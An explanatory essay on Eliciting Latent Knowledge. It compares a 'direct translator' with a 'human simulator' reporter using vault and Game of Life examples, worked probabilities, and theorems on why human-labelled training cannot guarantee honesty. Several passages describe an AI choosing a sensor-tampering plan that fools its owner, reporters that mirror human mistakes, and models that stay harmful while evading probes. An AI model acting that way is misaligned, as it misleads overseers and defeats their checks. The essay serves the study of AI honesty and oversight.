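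In the last case, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter doesn't have to decide whether this is one. But it should say clearly where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant descended from one that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The best account of the manufactured one in human terms may be that its atoms came together at random, or that something incomprehensible happened. An owner who wants a real strawberry can ask for one with the ordinary history, without first defining "strawberry".

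### Whether narrow answers are enough

Even a perfect f loses information that the human's net has no nodes for, such as where bacteria are living. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers a more worrying case, in which tiny machines could easily overpower humanity but people still appear to be in control after translation.

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but became tentatively more optimistic, mainly because events we can't understand matter only if they have consequences we can understand. Suppose the machines slightly bias brain events that people had assumed were random, so that humans eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without knowing how the machines work, people could notice that these events consistently favour paperclips.

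Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough because the AI's job resembles guarding the diamond. It has to keep people safe while they become wiser, and they can later decide the difficult questions about what they want. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such a reporter would miss subtle manipulation. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips, and five years later decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Every narrow question about those five years might have a correct, innocuous answer. They propose comparing many possible futures that looked equally good beforehand, such as ones with different advertisements. In almost all of them the person thinks making paperclips is a bad idea,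 which is a reason to distrust the one future where they don't. They call this proposal their best guess and say that much more work is needed to find out whether it is viable.

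## The human simulator: human inference from the predicted observations

The human simulator also sets the values of the human's nodes before it answers, so its replies come in the same terms as the direct translator's. It finds those values differently:

1. It takes b and a, and decodes the second part of the video, v, from z.
2. It discards everything else in z.
3. It runs inference in the human's net on b, a and v, which gives P_H(h | b, a, v).
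4. It reads the answer off the human's nodes, as the human would.

According to Christiano and colleagues, the human simulator fills in the human's nodes with what the human *would* believe after seeing that video and those actions, while the direct translator uses what the human *should* believe.

The human simulator answers with what a human would infer from everything in the video, not just from whether it shows a diamond. In one example, a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen, which rips long after the robber has left. Someone who watches the whole video can work out that the diamond was already gone while the picture still looked normal. So if asked whether the diamond was safe before the rip, the simulator will answer "no". If the screen never rips and nothing else looks odd, it will answer that the diamond is safe.

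P_H(h | b, a, v) describes ideal inference in the human's net. Real people overlook things that follow from their own beliefs, and a reporter might reproduce those mistakes. Its answers would still depend only on b, a and v.

For a plan that nobody has carried out, there is no recorded video, so the simulator has to average over the ones the predictor expects:

P(h | b, a) = Σ_z P_P(z | b, a) × P_H(h | b, a, v(z))

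Here v(z) is the video that z decodes to. The human simulator uses the predictor's net to forecast what people will see and the human's net to interpret it. Christiano and colleagues' code for the Game of Life does the same thing. It goes through the possible cell histories, works out the cell counts that humans would see in each, runs human inference on those counts, and weights each result by the probability of its history.

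### Two worlds with the same video

Take two settings of the predictor's latent nodes, z₁ and z₂, that share the same b and a and decode to the same v. The simulator must give the same answer for both:

answer for z₁ = P_H(h | b, a, v) = answer for z₂

The proof needs only the second step of the procedure. Once the simulator has discarded the rest of z, it cannot distinguish z₁ from z₂. If the decoder chooses some details of the video at random, the same argument applies to probabilities, so two settings that give the same distribution over videos also give the same distribution over answers.

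The direct translator can distinguish situations that produce the same predicted observations, because f uses the parts of z that the simulator discards. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show exactly the same picture. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

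The Game of Life provides another example. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each large region, and one object they recognise, called A, is motionless and has size four. Suppose A is really a two-by-two square of live cells. Four live cells in a ring around a dead one also stay still forever. If the rest of the grid is the same, the counts are identical at every step, so the simulator gives A the same probability whether the region contains the square or the ring. The direct translator checks for the square itself, so it finds A only when the region contains the square.

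Asking more questions doesn't get around this. The owner could ask whether the camera is working, whether anyone has entered the room, or whether the diamond is a fake, but every answer would still be a function of b, a and v, which the owner can already see. At best, the simulator saves the owner the work of drawing conclusions from them.

A reporter that answers differently in the two worlds is not a human simulator, but it is not necessarily honest either. It could be the reporter described earlier that uses z as a random seed.

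### The vault in numbers

A new pair of nets, with invented numbers, shows how far apart the two reporters can be.

The owner's net has a node for whether the diamond is present, with probability 0.9, and an independent node for tampering, with probability 0.01. The video shows a diamond if the diamond is present or if there is tampering. No arrow runs from the action sequence to these nodes, because the owner doesn't know of any connection.

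The predictor's net distinguishes between two actions. The routine action never affects the camera, and the diamond stays with probability 0.9. The exotic action corrupts the camera's memory with probability 0.95. It might be reading one memory location over and over, which Christiano and colleagues give as an example of something that looks innocuous to people but can corrupt adjacent locations. If the memory is corrupted, the diamond stays with probability only 0.1, perhaps because thieves no longer have to worry about the camera. Otherwise it stays with probability 0.9. The video shows a diamond if the diamond stays or the memory is corrupted.

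The translation map f is simple here. The predictor's node for the diamond sets the owner's node for the diamond, and corrupted memory counts as tampering.

Suppose the vault's AI takes the exotic action and the video shows a diamond. The human simulator works through the owner's net:

| Diamond present | Tampering | Probability before the video | Video shows diamond | Probability after the video |
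|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | yes | 0.009 / 0.901 = 1.00% |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | yes | 0.891 / 0.901 = 98.89% |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | yes | 0.001 / 0.901 = 0.11% |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | no | 0 |

The three rows that fit the video have a total probability of 0.901. Of that total, 0.9 comes from cases where the diamond is present, so the simulator gives the diamond's presence a probability of 0.9 / 0.901, or 99.9%.

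The direct translator starts from the predictor's net:

| Memory corrupted | Diamond present | Probability before the video | Video shows diamond | Probability after the video | Translator's answer for this z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | yes | 0.095 / 0.995 = 9.55% | present |
| yes | no | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | yes | 0.855 / 0.995 = 85.93% | gone |
| no | yes | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | yes | 0.045 / 0.995 = 4.52% | present |
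| no | no | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | no | 0 | (ruled out by the video) |

Averaged over z, the translator gives the diamond a probability of (0.095 + 0.045) / 0.995, or 14.1%. In each draw of z, the diamond is either there or not, and the translator's answer depends on the draw. The simulator gives 99.9% for all three rows that fit the video, as the same-video property requires.

Asking about tampering would be no better. The simulator gives tampering a probability of 1.1% (0.01 / 0.901), and the translator gives it 95.5% (0.95 / 0.995).

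In the predictor's net, a diamond on screen after the routine action means there is one in the room. In both nets, an empty pedestal on screen means there is no diamond in the room, whatever the action.

| Action | Video | Human simulator: diamond present | Direct translator: diamond present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | diamond | 99.9% | 100% |
| Routine | empty pedestal | 0% | 0% |
| Exotic | diamond | 99.9% | 14.1% |
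| Exotic | empty pedestal | 0% | 0% |

After routine actions, the reporters always give the same yes-or-no answers, so training on such cases doesn't rule out the simulator. They disagree only when the exotic action produces a good-looking video.

That case also matters most when the AI searches for plans. Suppose that, before acting, the AI ranks each plan by the probability the reporter assigns to the diamond being safe. The predictor assigns probability 0.995 to observing a diamond after the exotic action and 0.9 after the routine one.

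| Plan | Score from the human simulator | Score from the direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 × 0.999 = 89.9% | 90% |
| Exotic | 0.995 × 0.999 = 99.4% | 14% |

The search picks the routine plan when the reporter is the direct translator, but with the human simulator it picks the exotic one, and the diamond will probably be gone. Christiano and colleagues conclude more generally that if training produces the human simulator, the vault's AI again has an incentive to tamper with the sensors whenever this would fool the human. Adding a reporter would then achieve nothing, since a person rating the predicted videos would make the same mistake.

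### The same evidence under two models

For a recording of real events, the translator and the simulator use the same evidence and differ only in whose model interprets it. Averaged over z, the translator's answer comes from P_P(z | b, a, v), while the simulator's comes from P_H(h | b, a, v). Both distributions depend on b, a and v and on nothing else that happened in the vault, so the translator does better because it uses the predictor's model, not because it has extra observations.

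We can check this by putting the predictor's assumptions into the owner's net one at a time and rerunning the simulator with the exotic action and a video of a diamond.

| What the owner knows | Human simulator: diamond present |
|---|---|
| Neither of the facts below | 0.9 / 0.901 = 99.9% |
| The exotic action tampers with the camera 95% of the time | 0.9 / 0.995 = 90.5% |
| The diamond stays only 10% of the time when there is tampering | 0.892 / 0.901 = 99.0% |
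| Both facts | 0.14 / 0.995 = 14.1% |

If the owner knows both facts, the simulator gives exactly the direct translator's answer, without any new observation. Either fact alone makes little difference. An owner who knows that the camera is probably showing false footage, but sees no link between tampering and theft, goes back to the original 90% for the diamond, while one who knows about the link but thinks tampering is rare has little reason to worry about tampering.

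A simulator could imitate a much better-informed human, such as one who has spent years learning from AI assistants, but its answers would still leave out anything that isn't in that human's Bayes net.

Making the owner more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the owner knows that tampering usually goes with theft, and treats every action they don't understand as possible tampering. If they give tampering probability t, the simulator's probability that the diamond is still there after a good video is (0.9 − 0.8t) / (0.9 + 0.1t). This falls below one half only when t is above about 53%. An owner that suspicious would also reject the plans the AI is meant to find, which protect the diamond but are too complicated for the owner to follow.

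How reliable a single answer is depends on whether the events are real or imagined. With a real recording, z is a guess drawn from the predictor's beliefs about what happened. If the predictor's probabilities are accurate, the translator's answer from one draw matches the real vault about 76% of the time (0.141² + 0.859²). Its best guess over many draws, that the diamond is gone, is right 86% of the time, compared with 14% for the simulator's best guess that the diamond is present.

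For an imagined future, z determines both the video and whether the diamond is there, so a direct translator with access to z can answer for that particular future without guessing. The simulator discards this information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under varying standards of oversight, describes the human simulator as reporting what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. This description is fair when the owner is comparing imagined futures, but it could mislead someone thinking about a real recording, where the human's evidence is no more limited than the predictor's.

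Friedl and colleagues define a reporter that is similar to the human simulator and gives whatever answer the evaluator thinks most likely. They call it the evaluation simulator because the evaluator need not be a person. Their evaluator has the true model of the environment, so its mistakes come from not observing enough. But the vault's owner can see b, a and v, and their mistake comes from their net. If the predictor's net is the true one, an evaluator with the true model would say "gone" after the exotic action, and a reporter that simulated this evaluator would be right as often as the direct translator. To reproduce the failure in the vault example, Friedl and colleagues' framework would need an evaluator with its own subjective model, which they mention but leave out.

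Their example about computer code is closer to the vault example. A human engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to do the same. Some snippets contain subtle failures that the engineer misses, because the engineer can read all the code but doesn't understand well enough what it does. A reporter that predicts the engineer's labels will call these snippets correct.

### No motive to deceive

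The definition of a human simulator doesn't require the AI to study its owner and tell them what they want to hear, although the name can suggest this. The reporter evaluates P_H(h | b, a, v), which contains no term for the owner's approval or for what the owner will do next.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is better understood as a reporter that works out the answer for itself, much as a human would, without consulting the predictor's understanding. ELK aims to get a reporter with the right structure, one that looks the answer up in the predictor. According to the post, some people new to ELK misunderstand the problem, and its name may add to the confusion. They think the difficulty lies in what the reporter wants, and that training might teach it to look good to humans instead of answering correctly.

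In the Bayes-net model, reasoning as a human would and predicting what a human would conclude are the same calculation. The reporter in the vault example would therefore give 99.9% whether we describe it as sincerely mistaken or as accurately predicting its owner's mistakes.

The post also points out that a reporter could reason in concepts that aren't quite human and still answer every question that humans can answer. Such a reporter would replace P_H with the probabilities of some third net. The proof of the same-video property doesn't depend on the net being human, so it also covers these reporters, as long as they keep only b, a and v. They might notice a few tricks that people miss, but they could not tell apart two worlds that look the same.

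I would qualify the post's conclusion that such a reporter fails because it can't answer the hard questions, whatever its objective. This is true of the reporter on its own, since it has only the human's net to work with. But the whole system also contains the predictor, whose net gives the diamond only a 14.1% chance of being there. The system has what it needs for a better answer, and the reporter doesn't use it. The case therefore counts as a failure under Christiano and colleagues' rules, which count a case only if the model knows its answer is wrong.

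Whether the simulator's answers amount to deception depends on the definition. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about some claim, and the deceiver does not believe that claim. The intuitive test for intention is whether the agent would be just as willing to act differently if the outcome it wanted were guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, a weak player misleads another player about its weakness to avoid being attacked. If an attack were impossible, the weak player would have no reason to mislead the other.

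In the vault example, an owner who trusts the simulator will end up with a false belief about the diamond, which the predictor's own probabilities don't support. But if the owner were certain to approve the exotic plan whatever the reporter answered, the simulator would still give 99.9%, because the owner's decision isn't an input to the calculation. The simulator has no aim that guaranteed approval could satisfy, so it doesn't meet the test's condition about intention.

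A reporter that did aim to win approval could give the same answers in all of these cases, so the owner couldn't tell from the answers alone which kind of reporter they had. The owner would lose the diamond either way. The search for plans also requires no motive. It picks the exotic plan because 99.4% is higher than 89.9%.

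## Why training on human answers cannot separate the two

After routine actions in the numerical vault, the direct translator and the human simulator always agreed on yes or no. Christiano and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen throughout the training data of the baseline strategy, so the loss can't favour either reporter. The argument has four premises:

- People produce the labels by inference from b, a and v.
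- In the training cases this inference gives the right answer, and the predictor has the right answer too.
- Reporters that give the same answers get the same loss.
- The two reporters disagree only where inference from b, a and v misleads people, and nobody can put correct labels on such cases.

In the notation of *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the label for a question q is HumanAnswer(q, ω), where the observation ω consists of b, a and v. The human simulator evaluates this same expression, so it reproduces every label. The direct translator reproduces the labels because they are true and the predictor is right about these cases.

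When the direct translator and the human simulator have equal losses, something other than the data determines which one training produces, such as the network's initialization or a bias toward simpler solutions. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. The argument shows that a low loss is no evidence against the simulator, but not that gradient descent would find it.

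### Changing who writes the labels

A labeller might know something that a viewer of the video doesn't. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets a higher loss than the direct translator.

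Training still doesn't rule out a slightly different bad reporter, one that does the best inference it can in the human's net, like an observer patient enough to check all hundred weaknesses. If the predictor correctly predicted that the video would look clean, it must have inferred what the operator did, and Christiano and colleagues argue that this reporter would infer it too. If the predictor failed to infer it, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong, so the translator has no advantage in either case. The operator can only plan with ideas from the human's net, so the labels never cover a deliberate attack that relies on physics missing from that net.

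AI assistants could teach the operator new physics, but the bad reporter could then do its inference in the improved net. Gradient descent may also learn some things more efficiently than any process people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second could take far more compute to train, so even the improved net may lack some of what the predictor has learned. One could instead search directly for the changes to the human's net that most improve its predictions, but the best net might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People then couldn't use it to label anything except the observations.

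Christiano's post *a problem and three ideas* proposes using two labelling processes, a simple one and a better, more complex one. The simple process might be a person's quick judgement, while the complex one adds AI assistance or an eyewitness account. Cases where the complex process corrects the simple one count against a reporter that simulates the simple process, but not against one that simulates the complex process. Christiano hoped that a network would find the complex process harder to learn than honest answering. The proposal therefore depends on a preference for simplicity as well as on the labels. Without that preference, the model can learn whatever process produced the training data, and people cannot use that process to generate examples of its own failures.

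### When the reporters state probabilities

The two reporters tie exactly on yes-or-no answers, but the tie can break if they state probabilities. Suppose a routine action in the numerical vault is followed by a video of a diamond, the diamond is there, and the owner labels the case "present". The direct translator gives the diamond's presence a probability of 100%, and the human simulator gives it 0.9 / 0.901, or 99.9%.

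| What training compares the answer with | Loss of the direct translator | Loss of the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The label, after rounding the answer to yes or no | 0 | 0 |
| The label, using log loss (minus the log of the probability given to the label) | 0 | 0.0011 |
| The label, using squared error | 0 | 0.0000012 |
| The owner's own probability of 99.9%, using squared error | 0.0000012 | 0 |

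The translator has a lower log loss on the labels. The difference is tiny for one video, but over 10,000 such videos the translator assigns the full set of labels about 66,000 times the probability that the simulator does. If the owner writes down a probability instead of a label, only the simulator matches it perfectly.

A small change to the simulator removes the translator's advantage under log loss. The owner labels all of these videos "present", so a reporter that predicts the owner's label, rather than the owner's degree of belief, assigns "present" a probability of 100% and gets a loss of zero. This reporter still depends only on b, a and v, and it makes the same mistake about the exotic plan.

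The translator can also have a higher loss than the simulator when the reporter receives a single draw of z. Suppose the predictor is 1% unsure of something the owner can plainly see. One draw in a hundred will then contain the wrong value, and the translator will report it. The simulator will still answer correctly as long as the draw decodes to the correct video. So the equal-loss argument holds only if the predictor is at least as sure as the labellers about the training cases.

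### Where people are unsure

The reporters disagree where people are unsure as well as where they are fooled. If a power cut blanks the screen for the whole of v, the simulator answers from the owner's prior beliefs, while the translator reports what the predictor has inferred. The baseline strategy leaves such cases out of the training data because nobody can label them confidently from the video.

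The owner could label the examples after visiting the vault the next day. This would penalise a reporter that simulates someone watching the blank screen. But the predictor may also forecast what a visitor will see, and a bad reporter could add that forecast to b, a and v before running human inference. It would then match the new labels but still fail on any plan that also fools the visitor.

### Systematic errors in the labels

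If people make predictable mistakes in the training labels, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates this with an AI that has to learn what a strawberry is. One person puts objects on a pedestal, and another, User2, presses a button when they see a strawberry. User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button when the object is a scarf. No theory of strawberries predicts this, but a theory that includes the state of the control-room floor might. For a sufficiently advanced AI, the best classifier of the button presses "will always pass through User2".

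Purely random errors don't help the simulator, because it can't predict them either. *a problem and three ideas* also sets aside errors that the model can't identify. Suppose a person counting the chairs in a room misses a hidden one, and a more careful reviewer misses it too. If the predictor doesn't represent that chair either, the direct translator gives the same wrong number, so the wrong label doesn't give the simulator an advantage in training.

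Even rare errors can matter, because their effect grows with the number of labels, while a built-in preference for one reporter stays fixed. Suppose training favours the translator by the equivalent of 1,000 bits, and the translator gives each mistaken label a probability of 0.1%. Each mistake then costs it about 10 bits, so a hundred mistakes use up the whole advantage. If one label in 10,000 is wrong in a predictable way, this takes a million labels. (The numbers are invented, but *a problem and three ideas* makes the same point in general terms.)

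There is a related result about strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a learner with a single direction to find. Let r be its distance from the true answer, φ a bound on the bias that the weak labels add to the training gradient, and μ a positive constant. Near the truth, the average pull towards it is at least

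μr² − φr

This is positive only while r is greater than φ/μ. A learner that pre-training has brought close enough will improve, and can become more accurate than its teacher, but the guarantee ends once the distance r falls to φ/μ, which depends on the teacher's bias. The learner is much simpler than a reporter, and φ/μ limits only what the proof guarantees. Still, the result fits the idea that training from a good starting point can tolerate some systematic error, but not all of it.

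*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to separate the evaluator's errors from the task by describing the evaluator in each prompt. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's one-digit additions were correct. The reward favoured agreeing with the user to varying degrees, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described a completely unsuggestible evaluator, which the model had never seen in training. The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept its original tendency to agree. It is also obvious which answer an ideal evaluator would want in arithmetic. With the exotic plan, a model could still take "ideal evaluator" to mean a very careful human.

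### How many errors training could tolerate

Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside for most of their report. They see many promising ways to reduce these errors, but the direct translator and the human simulator would still tie with perfect labels. They also expect that a training method that preferred the translator on perfect data would still find it if the data had a few errors. They think the hard part is getting a method to prefer the translator at all.

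The grading scheme penalises an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, which removes one advantage of the simulator. A reader points out in the discussion under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that rewarding an exact match with a person's wording would favour the simulator, because predicting that wording requires a fairly good model of the person. But a labeller who is confidently wrong will still penalise an honest answer, as when an owner who is sure the diamond is present penalises the answer that it is gone.

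To deal with cases where the labeller is confident but wrong, Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be mistaken. If the labeller becomes unsure, they drop the case from the data. The critic can remove a large share of the cases as long as enough confident ones remain. They think criticism is relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the events and the human's reaction to them. Their main worry is that a sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, and they would rely on methods such as debate between AIs to prevent this.

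The tolerable error rate depends on how many labels the reporter needs. If 10,000 are enough, Christiano and colleagues say that training can tolerate any rate significantly below 1 in 10,000. If errors are independent, a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce one mistake on average, with only a 37% chance of none. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of no mistakes rises to 90%.

They also consider an error-free dataset of a billion labels and give a target error rate of 10⁻⁹. By the same calculation, that rate would again give only a 37% chance that every label is correct. A 90% chance would require an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰. Needing fewer labels would help, but not every way of reducing the number is safe. For example, a reporter that learns quickly because it shares parameters with the predictor may be reusing the predictor's model of people.

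People can't label a billion examples with extreme care, so Christiano and colleagues would concentrate on the influential ones. Given some held-out situations where the translator and the simulator disagree, influence functions estimate how much each training example affects the reporter's answers there. If a few examples turn the reporter into a simulator, people can relabel them carefully or throw them out. This only works if most of the training already favours the translator.

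*Trust Functions* (2026) applies a similar idea to strong models that learn from weak ones. It trains a function of a model's internal activations to identify which of the weak teacher's labels to trust, because treating all labels equally can badly damage learning when the student moves to unfamiliar data.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues turn the equal-loss argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for decisions and scores. Chance nodes describe the world, a decision node D represents the agent's answer, and a utility node U scores that answer. The diagram gives probabilities for every node except D. A policy specifies how the agent answers given what it observes, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of U.

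An environment can change, for example when the code to be checked gets harder. Friedl and colleagues represent a change by replacing some of the probabilities in the diagram, and they define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for each resulting variant of the environment. Training covers only some of the variants.

They write M* for the true diagram of the environment and Mᴬ for the agent's own, and they assume that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. For a question about a variable Y, their definitions are:

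| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Truthful | The answer is the actual value of Y. |
| Honest | The answer is the most probable value of Y under Mᴬ, given what the agent observes. |
| Robustly capable | The agent's policy is optimal in every variant in a given set, for a given utility. |
| Evaluation simulator | The answer is the evaluator's best guess about Y. |

#### When truth and honesty coincide

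Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. The agent's observations must single out a value of Y that is almost certainly right. Then, in almost all suitable environments, the agent's best guesses are always correct above some level of capability, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof starts from Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent which performs nearly optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have nearly correct beliefs about how each variable depends on its parents. Let δ be the most utility the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. Friedl and colleagues add up the errors over Y and all its ancestors, and find that the agent's probability for any value of Y is wrong by at most a constant times δ. Because the true probability of the right value is 1, the agent must consider that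 value the most likely once the error is below one half.

The condition on guessing is demanding, since Friedl and colleagues prove that it holds if and only if the observations determine Y with probability 1. In the numerical vault, after the exotic action and a good video, even someone with the predictor's net gives the diamond a 14.1% chance of being there, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. The theorem also requires that the agent's answer not affect anything its score depends on. Answers about old recordings meet this requirement, but it fails if an owner cancels a plan because of an answer and then scores the answer by what happened to the diamond.

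#### When the evaluator makes mistakes

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The theorem holds because the training utility is 1 when the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise, so an optimal agent gives the most likely verdict even when it believes something else.

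Suppose a piece of code contains a pattern that a capable agent recognises as a bug 95% of the time, but a human engineer approves such code 90% of the time. The optimal answer is "correct", although the agent believes the code is faulty. If the engineer approved such code only 30% of the time, the most likely verdict would be "faulty", and honesty would be optimal. Under log loss, however, the agent would do best in either case by predicting how often the engineer errs.

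The theorem leaves some room for honesty. An honest agent that loses reward on one answer in 10,000 doesn't have an exactly optimal policy, so it isn't robustly capable under this definition. Real training might well produce such an agent, and Christiano and colleagues hope to use this margin for error. The proof also determines the agent's answers only in the training variants, so an agent could copy the engineer's one blind spot and be honest about everything else.

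#### When training feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training but allows them in at least one variant outside it. If a training strategy is indifferent between all robustly capable agents, it may still produce an evaluation simulator. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define one utility that rewards the most likely truth and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator.
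2. Since the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are optimal there for both utilities.
3. In the variant where the evaluator is wrong, the two utilities reward different answers.
4. Consider an agent that is optimal everywhere for agreement with the evaluator. It is also optimal for truth throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may output it.

Friedl and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

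### What the assumption of indifference leaves open

The last step of the proof relies on indifference, meaning that the strategy may output any agent that is optimal in training. The simulator is optimal in training, so the strategy may output it. The theorem's main contribution is to state the conditions of the equal-loss argument exactly. It does not give a probability that the strategy will output the simulator.

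Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by the developers' ignorance. The algorithm may output either agent "for all the developers know", so the theorem shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent unless they know something about training that rules out the simulator. This is a reasonable warning about current methods, since nobody knows enough about gradient descent to rule out the simulator in general.

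The abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem doesn't establish this for strategies with a known preference among agents that behave equally well in training. For example, a method could score reporters only on their answers and break ties by choosing the shortest program. This method would find the direct translator if its program were always shorter than those of the reporters it tied with, though whether it is shorter is a separate question.

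Another option is to base feedback on the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues use a framework in which the training score can depend only on variables that the developers observe, and these don't include the agent's beliefs. They suggest interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, as a possible source of feedback. Similarly, *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activations, and uses them to reward a language model for factually correct claims.

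Looking inside the model doesn't by itself separate the translator from the simulator. The probes in *Features as Rewards* learn from labelled data, so they have the same problem as a reporter. In the Bayes-net model, a probe is a function of z, and so is the human simulator, because it decodes v from z. If both the translator and the simulator are available as probes, human labels can't separate them. A probe would help if it were too simple to run human inference but could still apply f. *Features as Rewards* uses very simple probes, which might work where the network represents the relevant fact simply.

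Probes can also stop working if training optimises against them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that, with a fixed probe, the training loss could fall to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the model became less harmful and less dishonest, and newly trained probes could still detect both properties. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used its probe only to read the trained models, and found evidence that they still represented the truth after reinforcement learning reduced their answers to a single verdict.

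These experiments give encouraging evidence about what networks retain, but the researchers had labels they trusted to check the probes against. The owner would have no such labels for the exotic plan, and a probe that had learned to recognise what looks safe to a person would have passed every earlier check.

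## Which reporter is simpler and which is faster

When the direct translator and the human simulator fit the training answers equally well, the learning method's other preferences decide between them. Christiano and colleagues try to control these preferences by adding a penalty to the loss:

total = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in the sample code). If two reporters have equal loss on the answers, training favours the one with the lower penalty, however small λ is. The obvious candidates for a penalty are complexity and slowness, and both penalties seem at first to favour the direct translator.

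### What each reporter has to specify

To run human inference, the simulator must contain the human's whole net, an inference procedure, and a way to extract b, a and v from z. The translator needs the map f. Both also have to turn the values of the human's nodes into words, so that part cancels out. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of something, then roughly

K(simulator) = K(human's net) + K(inference procedure) + K(extraction of b, a and v)

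K(translator) = K(f)

The human's net contains every human concept and all the relationships between them, while f only has to define the concepts. In an invented example, a human's net of twenty yes-or-no nodes with at most three parents each needs up to 160 probabilities. At ten bits each, that is 1,600 bits, not counting the arrows and the inference procedure. If each of f's twenty components compares two of the predictor's nodes, as in the dictionary entry about the 38th and 187th nodes, the definition of f must specify 40 nodes. Specifying one node out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so the whole of f takes about 400 bits.

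The gap widens if the reporter only has to answer one kind of question, or even a single question. The translator then needs one component of f, about 20 bits, while the simulator still needs most of the human's net. Christiano and colleagues think even one trustworthy answer could be useful, because training could then require a more general reporter to agree with it.

### When translation is more complex

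The simulator's length hardly depends on the predictor's net, but f can grow with it. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, and each human concept depends on 1,000 of them, with no pattern to their positions. Picking out one node takes about 43 bits, so each concept takes about 43,000 bits and all twenty take about 860,000, while the human's net still takes 1,600. Limiting the reporter to a single question no longer makes the direct translator shorter than the simulator, since one component of f is already longer than the human's net.

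Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room. A predictor might model the room in terms of rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and the function from its nodes to the number of people may get more complicated with each extra layer. They admit that this isn't very realistic and can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They expect a clean difference in physical level to be one of the easier cases for a suitable penalty to handle. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours. They find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing neural networks.

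The simulator may also reproduce much of the human's Bayes net with little added complexity, by reusing the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues don't make this their main counterexample. Preventing the reuse wouldn't solve the problem, because a simulator that builds its own model of people can still be simpler than the translator.

Counting the complexity of the predictor and the reporter together might help the translator. The human's net and f together contain a lot of information about the predictor's net, so the parameters of f could help define the predictor as well as the reporter. The predictor plus the translator might then be shorter than the predictor plus the simulator. Christiano and colleagues turn this idea into a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. The simulator works with any predictor that represents the videos in the same way,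 whereas f gives gibberish if the meanings of the nodes change.

A bad reporter can get around this penalty by memorising the predictor. Before answering, it checks a few details of the predictor's net. It simulates a human if they match what it memorised and gives nonsense answers otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising makes the reporter much more complex when the predictor has a long description, but even a net with an enormous number of nodes can have a short description if one rule governs them all. For example, a Game of Life grid of a million cells, run for 100 steps, has 10⁸ nodes that all obey the same rule.

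A predictor of our own world would also have to describe the world's starting conditions, including people and everything the predictor has learned about their psychology, so the predictor's own description couldn't be very short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to favor the translator. The simulator helps describe the people in the predictor's net just as well as the translator does, so the rest of the net still has to make up the difference.

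### Running time

The simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up in what the predictor has already inferred. But if an answer depends on a large share of the predictor's 10¹³ nodes, even a small operation on each one takes the translator a long time in total. A simulator whose running time depended only on the human's net would be faster once the predictor was large enough.

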